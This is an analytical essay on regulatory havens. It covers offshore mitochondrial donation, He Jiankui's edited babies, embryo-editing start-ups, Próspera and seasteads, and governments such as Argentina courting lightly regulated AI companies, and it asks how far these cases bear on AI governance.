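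Zhang said the team had gone to Mexico because there were no rules there. Two legal scholars, Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), disputed this in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, arguing that the team had broken Mexican federal regulations on fertility research. Their later correction added that the team had manipulated the eggs at a clinic in New York, then frozen the embryo and shipped it to Guadalajara for transfer to the mother. The hardest step therefore took place in the United States, the more restrictive country. The FDA responded in August 2017 with a letter telling Zhang to stop marketing the technique.

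Zhang had already worked abroad in 2003, when he and other New York researchers helped doctors in Guangzhou achieve a pregnancy by pronuclear transfer. None of the fetuses survived, and China banned the procedure that year.

The clinics that followed mostly sold mitochondrial donation to women with infertility rather than mitochondrial disease. In January 2017, a clinic in Kyiv announced a birth to an infertile woman without mitochondrial disease. A clinic in Athens and a Spanish company, Embryotools, ran a trial for women whose IVF had repeatedly failed, and its first baby was born in 2019. The theory is that young mitochondria help an older egg to develop.

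The low success rate of fertility treatment, especially for older women, helps explain the demand for mitochondrial donation for infertility. In the United States, the first embryo transfer leads to a live birth for 26% of women aged 35 to 37 but only 8% of those aged 41 to 42, according to *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of an investigation by the journal *Nature*. The investigation found clinics offering the procedure in Asia, Europe and the Americas. One in Kyiv, BioTexCom, charged from $7,400.

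### What doctors learned under licence and abroad

Britain moved more slowly. Parliament approved mitochondrial donation in February 2015, making the United Kingdom the first country to allow it explicitly, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Mitochondrial donation regulation crosses final legal hurdle in the United Kingdom* (2015). The fertility regulator licenses the clinic and the practitioner, and a committee then decides whether to approve each patient. The committee had approved 32 women by the time the Newcastle team published its results in July 2025.

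| | New York and Guadalajara | Athens | Newcastle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Avoid disease | Treat infertility | Avoid disease |
| Women in the results | 1 | 25 | 22 |
| Babies | 1 | 6 | 8, with another pregnancy under way |
| Mother's mitochondrial DNA remaining in the babies | Under 6% | 40–60% in one of the six | From undetectable to 16% |
| Comparison group | None | None | 39 women who had embryo testing instead |

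Mitochondrial DNA matters more for safety than the result clinics like to advertise. Some of the mother's mitochondria always travel with the nucleus, and in a few embryos their share later grows for reasons nobody understands. In the Athens baby, 40–60% of the mitochondrial DNA came from the mother, whose mitochondria were healthy. The same increase in a family with mitochondrial disease could make the child ill.

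This warning came from a trial abroad, and Hyslop and colleagues cite it. Although they worked offshore, the Athens researchers learned something important because they registered their trial, tested the children and published an unwelcome result. Zhang's team also published, but the boy's parents declined further testing of his mitochondria.

The British programme reported more about its failures than a clinic that announces only its births would. Of 160 attempts to move the nuclear material between fertilised eggs, a procedure called pronuclear transfer, 127 succeeded. About 36% of the women became pregnant, close to the 41% in the group that had embryo testing, but the rate per embryo transferred was 20%, compared with 39%. Embryos made by pronuclear transfer therefore seem less likely to survive. The comparison is imperfect because doctors assigned women to a treatment according to their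 mutations, not at random.

For infertility, the evidence is much weaker. In the Athens trial, three of six women under 36 had babies, as did three of the 19 older women. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether some of them would have succeeded with another round of ordinary IVF. An earlier study of 30 women, also without controls, produced one birth. Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, argues that the FDA's barriers deny infertile Americans a promising treatment. That may be right, but selling the procedure abroad without a proper trial will not settle the question. Many of the resulting children also get no long-term monitoring, according to 刘.

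Under British licensing, ten years passed between the vote in Parliament and the published results, and families with a serious mutation had few legal alternatives in the meantime. The licence also does little to reduce travel for infertility treatment, since it covers only mitochondrial disease.

### He Jiankui

He Jiankui, the best-known defector in reproductive medicine, was a Chinese scientist at a university in Shenzhen who did his work in China rather than offshore. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. The medical case was poor because clinics could already keep a father's infection from reaching the child by washing his sperm.

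The work became public in November 2018, when a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found documents for the trial in a Chinese clinical registry. He Jiankui then announced the birth of twin girls in online videos and defended the experiment at a scientific summit in Hong Kong. A third child was born the following year. The twins did not have the exact natural mutation he had set out to copy.

China already had guidelines against using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but they carried no specific criminal penalty. Provincial investigators concluded that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and sent other men to take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive fathers. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of illegal medical practice, fined him 3 million yuan and sentenced him to three years in prison. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. In 2021 China made implanting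 an edited embryo a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

Professional norms did not prevent the experiment. Several American scientists had known about the plan, and some objected in private, but none spoke out publicly. Norms had more effect afterwards, when scientific bodies condemned the work and no major journal published it. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed in 2019 to edit embryos against inherited deafness, Russia's health ministry said clinical use would be premature, and no birth followed.

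Condemnation did not eliminate demand either. Within weeks of He Jiankui's announcement, a fertility clinic in Dubai wrote to ask him for training in embryo editing.

The affair helped keep the American rider in place. A House subcommittee dropped the rider in 2019, but the full committee restored it after supporters cited the Chinese experiment, Scientific American reported.

### The companies now hoping to edit embryos

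Several start-ups took up embryo editing in 2025, and some of their founders have talked openly about working abroad.

| Company | Stated aim | Where it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Preventing hereditary disease | Possibly the United Arab Emirates |
| Bootstrap Bio | Making genetic technology commonplace, including for intelligence | Has considered gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a special zone in Honduras |
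| Manhattan Genomics | Preventing inherited disease | Closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders |
| Origin Genomics, its successor | Correcting severe inherited disease | Only the United States |

The reporter Katherine Long told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that embryo editing is legal in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, has estimated that editing could eventually cost $2,000 to $5,000 per IVF cycle, which usually produces several embryos. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry of the company Nucleostream suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and said this would probably take 12 to 24 months with enough money. A month earlier, three professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy had estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

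Those three bodies also issued a nonbinding call for a ten-year global ban on heritable editing, according to *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, an article by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group. More than 70 countries prohibit heritable editing, and a Council of Europe treaty forbids it in the countries that have ratified the treaty, but no treaty bans it worldwide.

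The United States has so far kept its ban. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2027 spending bill that passed in June 2026 still includes the rider. Some of the pressure to relax the ban comes from abroad. Peter Marks, then the FDA official in charge of gene therapies, said the country might have to reconsider the ban if others allowed the practice, according to Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances*. A race to the bottom could start this way, though Marks was describing a possible choice, not recommending one.

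Other pressure comes from inside the country. Deseret News (2026) reports that eighteen states have passed laws to give patients with rare diseases access to individually tailored experimental treatments. Origin Genomics employs an adviser who helped lead such changes, and the company plans to offer mitochondrial donation if new federal or state legislation authorises it. A state law alone may not be enough, because a state cannot repeal a federal ban, but a company that can win an exemption at home has less reason to move abroad.

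Meanwhile, the science keeps improving without havens. American scientists reported in June 2026 that they had edited embryos with a more precise technique (Dattaro, 2026, *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*). They did not intend the embryos for pregnancy.

### Why so little has moved

Few offshore births from mitochondrial donation are known, but nobody keeps a full count and clinics do not have to report them. Three children are known to have been born from edited embryos, all through one project in the scientist's own country. None of the start-ups had announced a pregnancy when Undark surveyed them in April 2026.

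Low demand explains much of this. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can test their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing offers a clear advantage only when every embryo would inherit the disease. Researchers estimated in 2019 that this applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year across 19 disorders. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, but few could pay for treatment abroad.

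Berry answers that the real market is enhancement, meaning taller or cleverer children. That market could be far larger. However, thousands of genes and the environment shape intelligence, so changing a few genes may do very little, and a company that promised cleverer children could not yet deliver them.

Teams can work around a shortage of skilled staff in permissive countries. Moving a nucleus between eggs is delicate work, but Zhang's team did it in New York, which avoided the need to find staff in Mexico. Funding is also becoming easier to find. The US government does not fund research that creates or destroys human embryos, but Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has invested in Preventive.

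Patents give their holders some control over how gene editing is used in other countries. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses CRISPR and two newer, more precise editing methods, and its written licences prohibit changing the human germline. A company that relied on such a licence for lawful therapies would risk losing it if it edited the germline. A clinic with no other business, in a country where the patents do not apply, would have much less to fear.

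Some host countries have tightened their rules, as China did in 2003 and 2021, but a clinic in Ukraine was still selling mitochondrial donation in 2026. When only some hosts act, the trade may move to others, as it did with commercial surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for pay. India, Thailand and Nepal closed commercial surrogacy to foreigners in 2015. Some of the trade moved to Cambodia, which banned it the next year, and clients then turned to countries such as Ukraine and Georgia. Each closure made surrogacy harder to arrange, but enough demand remained to support the trade elsewhere.

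### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers could divide their work between countries as Zhang did. A company could train a model where it has chips and staff, then copy the trained parameters to a country that allows their use. Regulators who controlled only the final step would miss the training, just as the Mexican authorities could not inspect a laboratory in New York.

The small number of offshore births is weak evidence that AI developers would stay in restrictive countries. A clinic selling 1,000 of BioTexCom's cheapest packages would take in $7.4 million, while a leading AI model can earn billions. If low demand is the main reason embryo editing has not moved, the same restraint will not apply to an industry with eager customers and much larger profits.

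A botched edit would also spread more slowly than a dangerous open-weight AI model. The edit could be terrible for the child, but a rogue clinic adds only a few victims to the total. Suppose an embryo has one edited copy of a gene and everyone in the family line later has two children. Each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting the edit, so the expected number of carriers stays at one per generation, and a generation lasts about 25 years. People could copy a leaked model thousands of times in a day, so a single leak could undo everyone else's restraint.

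Secrecy may also be easier in AI. Fertility clinics have to advertise for patients, and He Jiankui wanted scientific recognition. A developer that used a powerful model only inside the company would need neither customers for the model nor recognition for building it.

Outsiders may have more control over AI than over CRISPR in one respect. A competent laboratory can use CRISPR without a licence, but a developer training a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips that it cannot make itself.

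## Can charter cities, special zones and seasteads host activities banned elsewhere?

Próspera, where Bootstrap Bio has considered running trials, is in Honduras, but a company there can follow another country's regulations or propose its own. It is the best-known attempt to build a new jurisdiction for people who find existing ones too strict. Others have tried this at sea, and a lobby in Washington wants to do it on American federal land.

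A special economic zone is an area inside a state with its own tax, customs or regulatory rules. Thibault Serlet, a former consultant to charter city projects, gave Pharmaceutical Technology an estimate of about 5,000 such zones. A charter city is a zone meant for people to live in, with much wider powers that can include its own business law, courts and public services. A seastead is a permanent settlement on a platform at sea. None of the three is sovereign.

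| | Where its legal powers come from | Who can withdraw them |
|---|---|---|
| Special economic zone | A law of the host state | The host's legislature or courts |
| Charter city | A law or constitutional amendment of the host state, sometimes backed by a treaty | The host, though it may owe compensation |
| Seastead near a coast | Permission from the coastal state | The coastal state |
| Seastead on the high seas | The state whose flag it flies | The flag state |

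### Romer's idea and the Honduran version

The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009 as a way out of poverty. Many poor countries have bad rules, and investors don't believe promises to improve them. In Romer's plan, such a country would set aside empty land and invite a well-governed one, such as Canada, to run a city there under its own laws. The city would be open to anyone who chose to move there. His model was Hong Kong, where British administration worked well enough that China copied parts of it in its own special zones.

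The foreign guarantor would make the city's commitments credible, like those of successful tax havens, because an investor who distrusted the host country could still trust Canada. Romer wanted to import tested rules and a government accountable for them. Many later supporters instead want a place to do things that well-governed countries forbid, such as selling an unapproved treatment.

Honduras amended its constitution in 2011 to allow charter cities. Romer broke with the government in September 2012, after officials signed a deal with private investors without telling the transparency commission he was to serve on. The Supreme Court struck the law down the following month. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the zones, recounts that Congress removed the four judges who had opposed the law that December, then passed a similar scheme under a new name in January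 2013. Its zones are called ZEDEs, from the Spanish for "employment and economic development zones".

Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, became a ZEDE in 2017. It has no guarantor country. An American company runs it and plans to profit by selling land and charging for government services.

### How a company chooses its rules

Honduran criminal law generally still applies in Próspera. For most other purposes the zone writes its own rules, which run to more than 4,000 pages. Frazee, in *The Role of Regulatory Insurance for Traditionally Regulated Industries*, a guide for companies in the zone, explains that a business in a regulated industry such as medicine or banking can choose among four options:

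- the rules of one of about thirty approved countries, including the United States, Singapore and Honduras itself
- a regulation that the company drafts and the zone's authorities approve
- a regulation that the zone has already approved for someone else
- the zone's common law code, which leaves most questions to arbitrators after somebody has suffered harm.

A clinic that chooses to operate under Houston's rules does not need a permit from Houston. It could instead hire a retired Houston inspector to swear that it would have qualified for one.

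According to Frazee's *Petition for Optimal Regulation*, a company that wants its own regulation must present the exact text at a public meeting, word it so that competitors can use it too, and propose a scientific way to test whether it works. While the petition is pending, a company that follows its own draft in good faith is exempt from the triple damages that other companies in regulated industries risk under the common law option.

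Insurers do much of a regulator's work. Companies in regulated industries, except some farming, food and building firms, must buy insurance to operate legally, and the insurer can inspect the company, demand changes or cancel the policy. An insurer that must pay for injuries has a good reason to turn away reckless clients, and it may understand a new technology better than an official would.

But the insurer of last resort is an affiliate of the zone's operator, which earns more when more businesses come. The minimum cover is also small. Frazee's *Regulatory Insurance Explained* puts it at $500,000 for a health business, with the premium capped at $7,080 a year. If a treatment badly injured ten patients and each won $1 million, a minimum policy would pay a twentieth of the total. The patients would have to get the rest from the clinic and its owners, who might not have it.

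The gap is much wider for AI. The list in Frazee's *Regulated Industries* includes neither software nor AI development, so an AI developer could operate under the common law code without choosing any industry rules. As an ordinary resident company, it would need $20,000 of cover. The zone makes companies liable for damage from hazardous activities even if they were careful, but a claim against a bankrupt developer is worth very little.

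### Gene therapies for visitors

The treatments sold in Próspera so far aim to slow ageing and do not change the genes that patients pass on to their children. Minicircle, of Austin, Texas, sells a therapy that makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. Fortune (2023) reported that it cost $25,000 and that the company had published no trial data. The longevity campaigner Bryan Johnson was a customer. According to Progress Educational Trust, Minicircle now has a waiting list for a second therapy, based on the protein klotho, which it plans to offer in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama. If one of these countries changed its law, the company could still turn to the other two.

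Within six months of incorporating in Próspera, another company, Unlimited Bio, was selling a therapy to grow small blood vessels. Russia had approved the same therapy in 2011 for poor circulation in the legs. The company now wants to combine it with follistatin in healthy people over 45. Its chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, told Pharmaceutical Technology that most of its patients come from outside Honduras and that he does not expect American or European regulators to accept human data from Próspera.

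That last admission weakens defenders' argument that a permissive zone can test ideas quickly and the rest of the world can adopt the good ones. Próspera advertises that a regulated product can reach the market there in three to nine months for $50,000 to $300,000, compared with 5 to 15 years and at least $300 million under American federal rules. Much of that extra time and money, however, goes to the trials that show whether a drug works. According to the registry entry for Unlimited Biotechnology's *CALM-AF-AI*, the combined trial, patients know what they are getting and are not assigned at random, so the trial will provide weak evidence of any benefit. After critical coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Unlimited Bio published a defence of its protocol and its small number of participants.

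Miguel Forte, who heads the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, thinks regulators should move faster but warns against "playing with fire before we know how to control fire". The defenders' best reply is that patients consent. An adult who spends $25,000 on an unproven injection mostly risks their own health, and may reasonably think a regulator too cautious. That makes it hard to answer I. Glenn Cohen's question about whether to punish such travellers at home. But consent cannot justify an experiment that endangers people in other countries, as the worst AI projects would.

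### Repeal, ruling and arbitration

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 on a promise to abolish the zones. Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022 but never completed the matching change to the constitution. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole system had been unconstitutional from the beginning.

Each side says the other packed the court. Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), the investors' main pleading, calls the 2024 court "stacked" and points out that earlier judges had upheld the zones three times. Critics reply that the zones exist only because Congress removed the judges who had rejected the first version. I think both complaints have some merit, and together they show that a constitutional guarantee offers little protection in a country where politicians can replace the court.

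The investors had prepared for this by trying, in effect, to use a series of treaties in place of Romer's guarantor country. The ZEDE law entitled them to at least ten years of protection if Congress repealed it. It also entitled them to any better treatment that Honduras gave to the other parties to its trade agreements. Honduras then signed an investment treaty with Kuwait that guaranteed the zones' legal stability for 50 years. The American investors argue that this guarantee extends to them through both the ZEDE law and a similar clause in the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic.

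In December 2022 they took Honduras to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. They first claimed about $10.7 billion, and news reports still repeat that figure, but they now ask for $1.63 billion if they cannot have their rights restored. Their experts reach it in three steps:

1. The project would have been worth $2.7 billion if every phase had succeeded.
2. The first phases had a 69.8% chance of success and a later expansion 48.7%. Allowing for what the land would fetch after a failure, the expected value is $1.69 billion.
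3. The property is now worth $63.7 million, which they subtract.

The 69.8% figure comes from survival rates of American property and management companies, which seems generous for a private city in Honduras. Even so, $1.63 billion is roughly 4% of Honduras's annual GDP.

The tribunal has not decided who is right. In March 2026 it refused to hear Honduras's objections separately from the main case, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026). One of those objections is that the trade agreement lets a state protect its essential security interests.

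Nasry Asfura, who became president in January 2026, is friendlier to investors. He signed the ICSID Convention on 6 March, reversing Castro's withdrawal (IISD, *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims*, 2026), and the country's membership resumed on 16 August. But the zones were still legally void in September, according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026). That month the state's legal office filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, which responded by proposing talks (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). Honduras's National Anti-Corruption Council also wants talks, to settle what the court's ruling left open (Sarmiento, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*, 2026). In October, Tercera Información described a new push to bring the zones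 back.

Próspera has stayed open throughout. It had more than 300 companies in late 2025, and its investors concede that the government never forced it to close. They say the government's hostility still hurt, because they had hoped to raise $500 million by 2025 but have raised about $166 million. At least with foreign investors, local employees and a large legal claim, an enclave can evidently survive for years under a government that wants it gone, which might be all the time a dangerous AI project needs.

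Investment treaties can make it expensive for a state to close a haven, but they do not prevent it. Compensation depends on the profits that investors expected, so it grows with the haven's success. A state that had promised 50 years of freedom to a leading AI developer could face a claim far larger than Próspera's. Honduras repealed its law anyway, and under the trade agreement a state that loses can pay money instead of returning property. Other governments could help with the cost, or agree in advance that their investment treaties do not protect AI projects above some level of danger. The essential security argument might also succeed, but a state would be unwise to rely on it before a tribunal has ruled.

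### Seasteads and the law of the sea

Seasteaders hope to avoid having a host state, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes that difficult. A coastal state has sovereignty over the water up to 12 nautical miles from its shore. Up to 200 miles out, in its exclusive economic zone, it alone can authorise artificial islands and commercial installations, and its customs, safety and immigration laws can apply on them. People may build on the high seas beyond that zone, but no state can claim territory there. A ship on the high seas is generally under the jurisdiction of its flag state alone, and any country's navy may board a ship that has no nationality.

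In early 2019 an American, Chad Elwartowski, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, moved into a small floating home off Phuket. Its builders said it was just outside the 12-mile limit. The Thai authorities accused the couple of threatening the country's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple had already fled when the navy towed the home ashore that April. Whether a private house counts as a commercial installation is debatable, and the navy acted without waiting for the question to be settled.

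The Seasteading Institute instead sought a government's permission, and in January 2017 it signed a memorandum with French Polynesia to study a floating settlement with its own legal framework. Local people objected to a tax-favoured enclave for rich foreigners, and in 2018 the government said that the agreement had expired and had never been binding. Sealand has lasted far longer than either project, although its data business did not survive.

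A seasteader's strongest legal position is to operate a ship on the high seas under a permissive flag. If Liberia registered a floating data centre and allowed any activity on board, other countries would have no general right to board it. They could still refuse it fuel, spare parts and network links, or pressure Liberia, as port states did over substandard ships.

### Freedom cities in the United States

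Donald Trump proposed in March 2023 to hold a contest and charter up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. The Freedom Cities Coalition, which has links to Próspera, took up the idea after his return to office. Its supporters want zones where companies could test anti-ageing treatments or build nuclear reactors without approval from the usual federal agencies. By the end of 2025 Congress had passed no law to create a freedom city.

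Such a city would need that law, because moving to federal land does not free anyone from federal regulation. The spending rider against embryo editing, for instance, would apply there as it does in Boston unless Congress made an exception. The host government would support these zones, though perhaps only until the next election. For AI, the most important difference from Próspera is that these zones would be inside the country with the leading developers and easy access to chips.

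### Power and chips

Próspera could easily give an AI company a legal seat. It offers to register one in about a day and tax it at an effective 1% of gross income. It could also host a modest number of servers running a copied model, but training a frontier model there would be much harder. Roatán's electricity company built its grid around a propane plant of about 28 megawatts, and a leading AI data centre uses hundreds of megawatts. A developer would have to build its own power station and import its chips. The United States could block the sale of those chips, and the few companies that make them could refuse to sell. A seastead would face the same obstacles and have less space.

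Enclaves in rich countries have better prospects. Dubai's financial centre has its own commercial law and courts, and it has thrived because the United Arab Emirates wants it to. A zone like that could get electricity and perhaps chips, but only with the support of the surrounding state. Other governments would then have to deal with that state rather than the enclave.

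## Which governments are offering themselves as homes for lightly regulated AI?

Argentina has gone further than any zone or seastead by offering a whole country as a home for lightly regulated AI. On 4 June 2026, President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, published an article in the *Financial Times* inviting AI companies to move to Argentina. *Milei promises tech firms new laws and 'unregulated' AI in Argentina* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) reports that they promised to keep AI unregulated, to create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, and to offer AI companies the most attractive legal and tax environment anywhere. They hoped Buenos Aires would become for AI what Amsterdam was for seventeenth-century trade.

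### What the Argentine bill would do

The government had sent Congress a bill six days earlier. Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026) would replace the companies law of 1972. Only a few of its 277 articles concern AI, and they would create two kinds of company. An "automated company" does its ordinary business through algorithms or AI agents, without employees. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a company whose members can hold crypto tokens and whose software makes some or all of its decisions.

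| Promise or report | What the articles on automated companies and DAOs provide |
|---|---|
| AI will stay unregulated | No such commitment |
| Companies can run without people | An automated company needs no employees, but a DAO needs at least one human legal representative |
| A human promoter has unlimited liability | Only for the costs of setting up a DAO, and only until it is on the public register |
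| AI companies will pay less tax | No tax cut |

The third row matters most for safety. The promoter, who signs the founding document, has unlimited liability for obligations "at formation" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*), but those are debts such as a lawyer's fee, and the company takes them over once it registers. If a DAO with $50,000 in assets later caused $10 million of damage, its victims could collect $50,000 from the company. To get more from the human representative, they would have to show deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or a breach of the law, the company's rules or its instructions. A court could also make the owners pay if they had used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights.

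Ordinary companies limit their owners' liability too, so this is less radical than Milei's article suggests. The bill also gives legal personality to the company, not to the AI system that runs it. But inspectors would need a court order to examine parts of a DAO's software that are trade secrets. Companies could also choose arbitration and foreign law for corporate disputes, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*.

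*A robot oasis and billionaire's playground in Argentina?* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) reports that the technology writer Maximiliano Firtman noticed the promised tax cuts were missing. A separate scheme, the "Super RIGI", would guarantee favourable taxes and other conditions for 30 years to investments above $1 billion, which could help a large data centre but not a small automated company.

The bill has moved slowly. A Senate committee began debating it on 24 June but ended that session without issuing a report. The government's allies revived the debate on 11 August, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, and the bill was still in committee on 2 October, according to AgendAR's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026). As drafted, it would take effect 180 days after publication, so it could not have been in force by December 2026. A rival bill in the lower house,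 the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies, but with rules on human responsibility and on identifying their real owners.

Sturzenegger told senators there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Another official argued that the 1972 law was written for a very different technology. Critics of the plan worried about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

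The historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what would deter an AI-run company from crime, since nobody can send it to prison. Elisa Carrió, an opposition leader, called the plan a social experiment with terrible consequences for freedom, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* (2026). But Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the state companies inspectorate, said in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that press coverage had exaggerated what the bill would do. He proposed giving AI legal personality so that the state could regulate it.

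Harari's objection is strongest for a company with few assets and no one closely watching it. Such a company could commit fraud, but it would not be training a frontier model. The bill does nothing about the chips and electricity a frontier developer would need. Argentina has 29 data centres, compared with 5,427 in the United States, and its grid barely meets existing demand, the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune reports. OpenAI and an Argentine partner plan a $25 billion data centre project in Patagonia, but they announced it in 2025, before the bill existed, and a data centre would not move OpenAI's staff or headquarters.

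### What other governments are selling

Most governments that court AI companies are selling something other than weak safety rules.

| Government | Main attraction | Does it mean weaker safety rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | A promise not to regulate, and new kinds of company | Yes, if the government keeps the promise |
| United Arab Emirates | Energy, land and state-backed investment | Not in itself |
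| Saudi Arabia | Energy and investment, plus a proposal to let some data centres operate under foreign law | Depends on the foreign law |
| Japan | Freedom to train on copyrighted works, and an AI law without fines | Partly |
| Austria | Stable law inside the European Union | No |

In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American partners, including OpenAI, announced a computing campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The campus needs American chips, so the United States can attach conditions to their export. A country can attract computing with cheap power and still strictly regulate what companies do with it.

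Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published in 2025, would let data centres there operate under another country's law. Its main purpose is to reassure foreign governments and companies about their data. Próspera offers a similar choice of foreign rules. A state that lets guests choose which country's law applies to them could end up hosting activities it would not have approved itself.

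Japan amended its copyright law in 2018 to let companies copy works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner. The exception mainly disadvantages writers and artists, and it does not affect how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. Japan's 2025 AI law is closer to an offer of light regulation. It relies on guidance and cooperation instead of fines, and the government has said it wants Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

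### Austria's offer of protection from Washington

Austria's offer grew out of a dispute in which Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, wanted more limits on the use of its AI than the US government did. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

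In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1 in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

According to Toma's (2026) guest column *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Austria reportedly urged the European Union to explore attracting Anthropic. In June, American restrictions had cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model for several weeks, disrupting businesses and governments across Europe.

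Austria was in effect offering protection from another government. Anthropic would have come under the EU's AI Act, which is stricter than American federal law, but it could have expected more predictable treatment. Moving might have made AI safer by helping a developer keep limits that its home government opposed. But the same protection would help a developer escape a justified American order to stop a dangerous project, so other countries cannot judge such an offer without knowing what the company is trying to avoid.

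Toma doubts that Europe could provide much protection, because a company that moved there would still depend on American chips and cloud services. The United States could use that dependence to pressure the company.

### What most countries already allow

A government can have weak rules without advertising itself as a haven. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies deploy AI. The researchers looked for rules on assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

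Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU had a binding rule requiring developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so officials would often have to wait for someone to misuse a system before they could act.

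Milei's promise not to regulate AI therefore offers developers little they couldn't already find in many countries. Its value depends on whether Argentina would stay permissive after other countries tightened their rules. A later government could reverse the policy, as Honduras did with its zones.

Some countries with small AI industries are instead moving toward stricter rules. Schwab and colleagues report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 countries. One explanation is that these countries have no frontier developer to lose. But drafts can change, and a country may struggle to enforce a strict law against a company with no staff or property there.

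Companies may also be able to comply with strict countries' rules without moving. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how far European rules will spread. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documentation, which costs little. The other is that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would be expensive. If the first view is right, companies have little reason to relocate to avoid most current rules, but those rules also do little to make the model safer elsewhere.

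### Rivalry and threats to leave

Abiri sees the main pressure to deregulate as coming from rivalry between the United States and China. He calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. It depends on three assumptions, all of which Abiri rejects:

- **Moving faster creates a lasting lead.** The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
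- **Safety rules seriously slow developers down.** Some companies say that well-designed rules streamline their work, and clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors.
- **The country that moves fastest becomes safer.** Dangerous capabilities soon spread to rivals and criminals, and a country that has dismantled its safeguards is less able to cope.

If both countries act on this belief, both end up less safe, which is the "mutually assured deregulation" of Abiri's title.

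Companies use this fear in lobbying. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" created by individual American states' AI laws. The worry is that Chinese developers gain while American ones comply, even if no company relocates. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to beat China, but it never became law.

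Regulation does burden developers, however, because testing takes time and staff, and a delay can matter a great deal when a rival is only months behind. Abiri's figures on the shrinking gap show that a lead is hard to keep, but they also show that a slow approval process could easily lose it. The claim that investment flows towards regulated markets is hard to reconcile with Toma's figure that private AI investment in the United States is nearly ten times that in the EU, though regulation is only one possible reason for the difference. Much of the research Abiri cites on regulation and innovation concerns pollution controls, which are a poor guide to the effects of a ban.

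A sensible government would therefore compare the cost of each rule with the risk it reduces. It should also treat threats to leave with some scepticism. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He was talking about withdrawing a product from a market, not moving the laboratory, and days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company stayed after the law passed.

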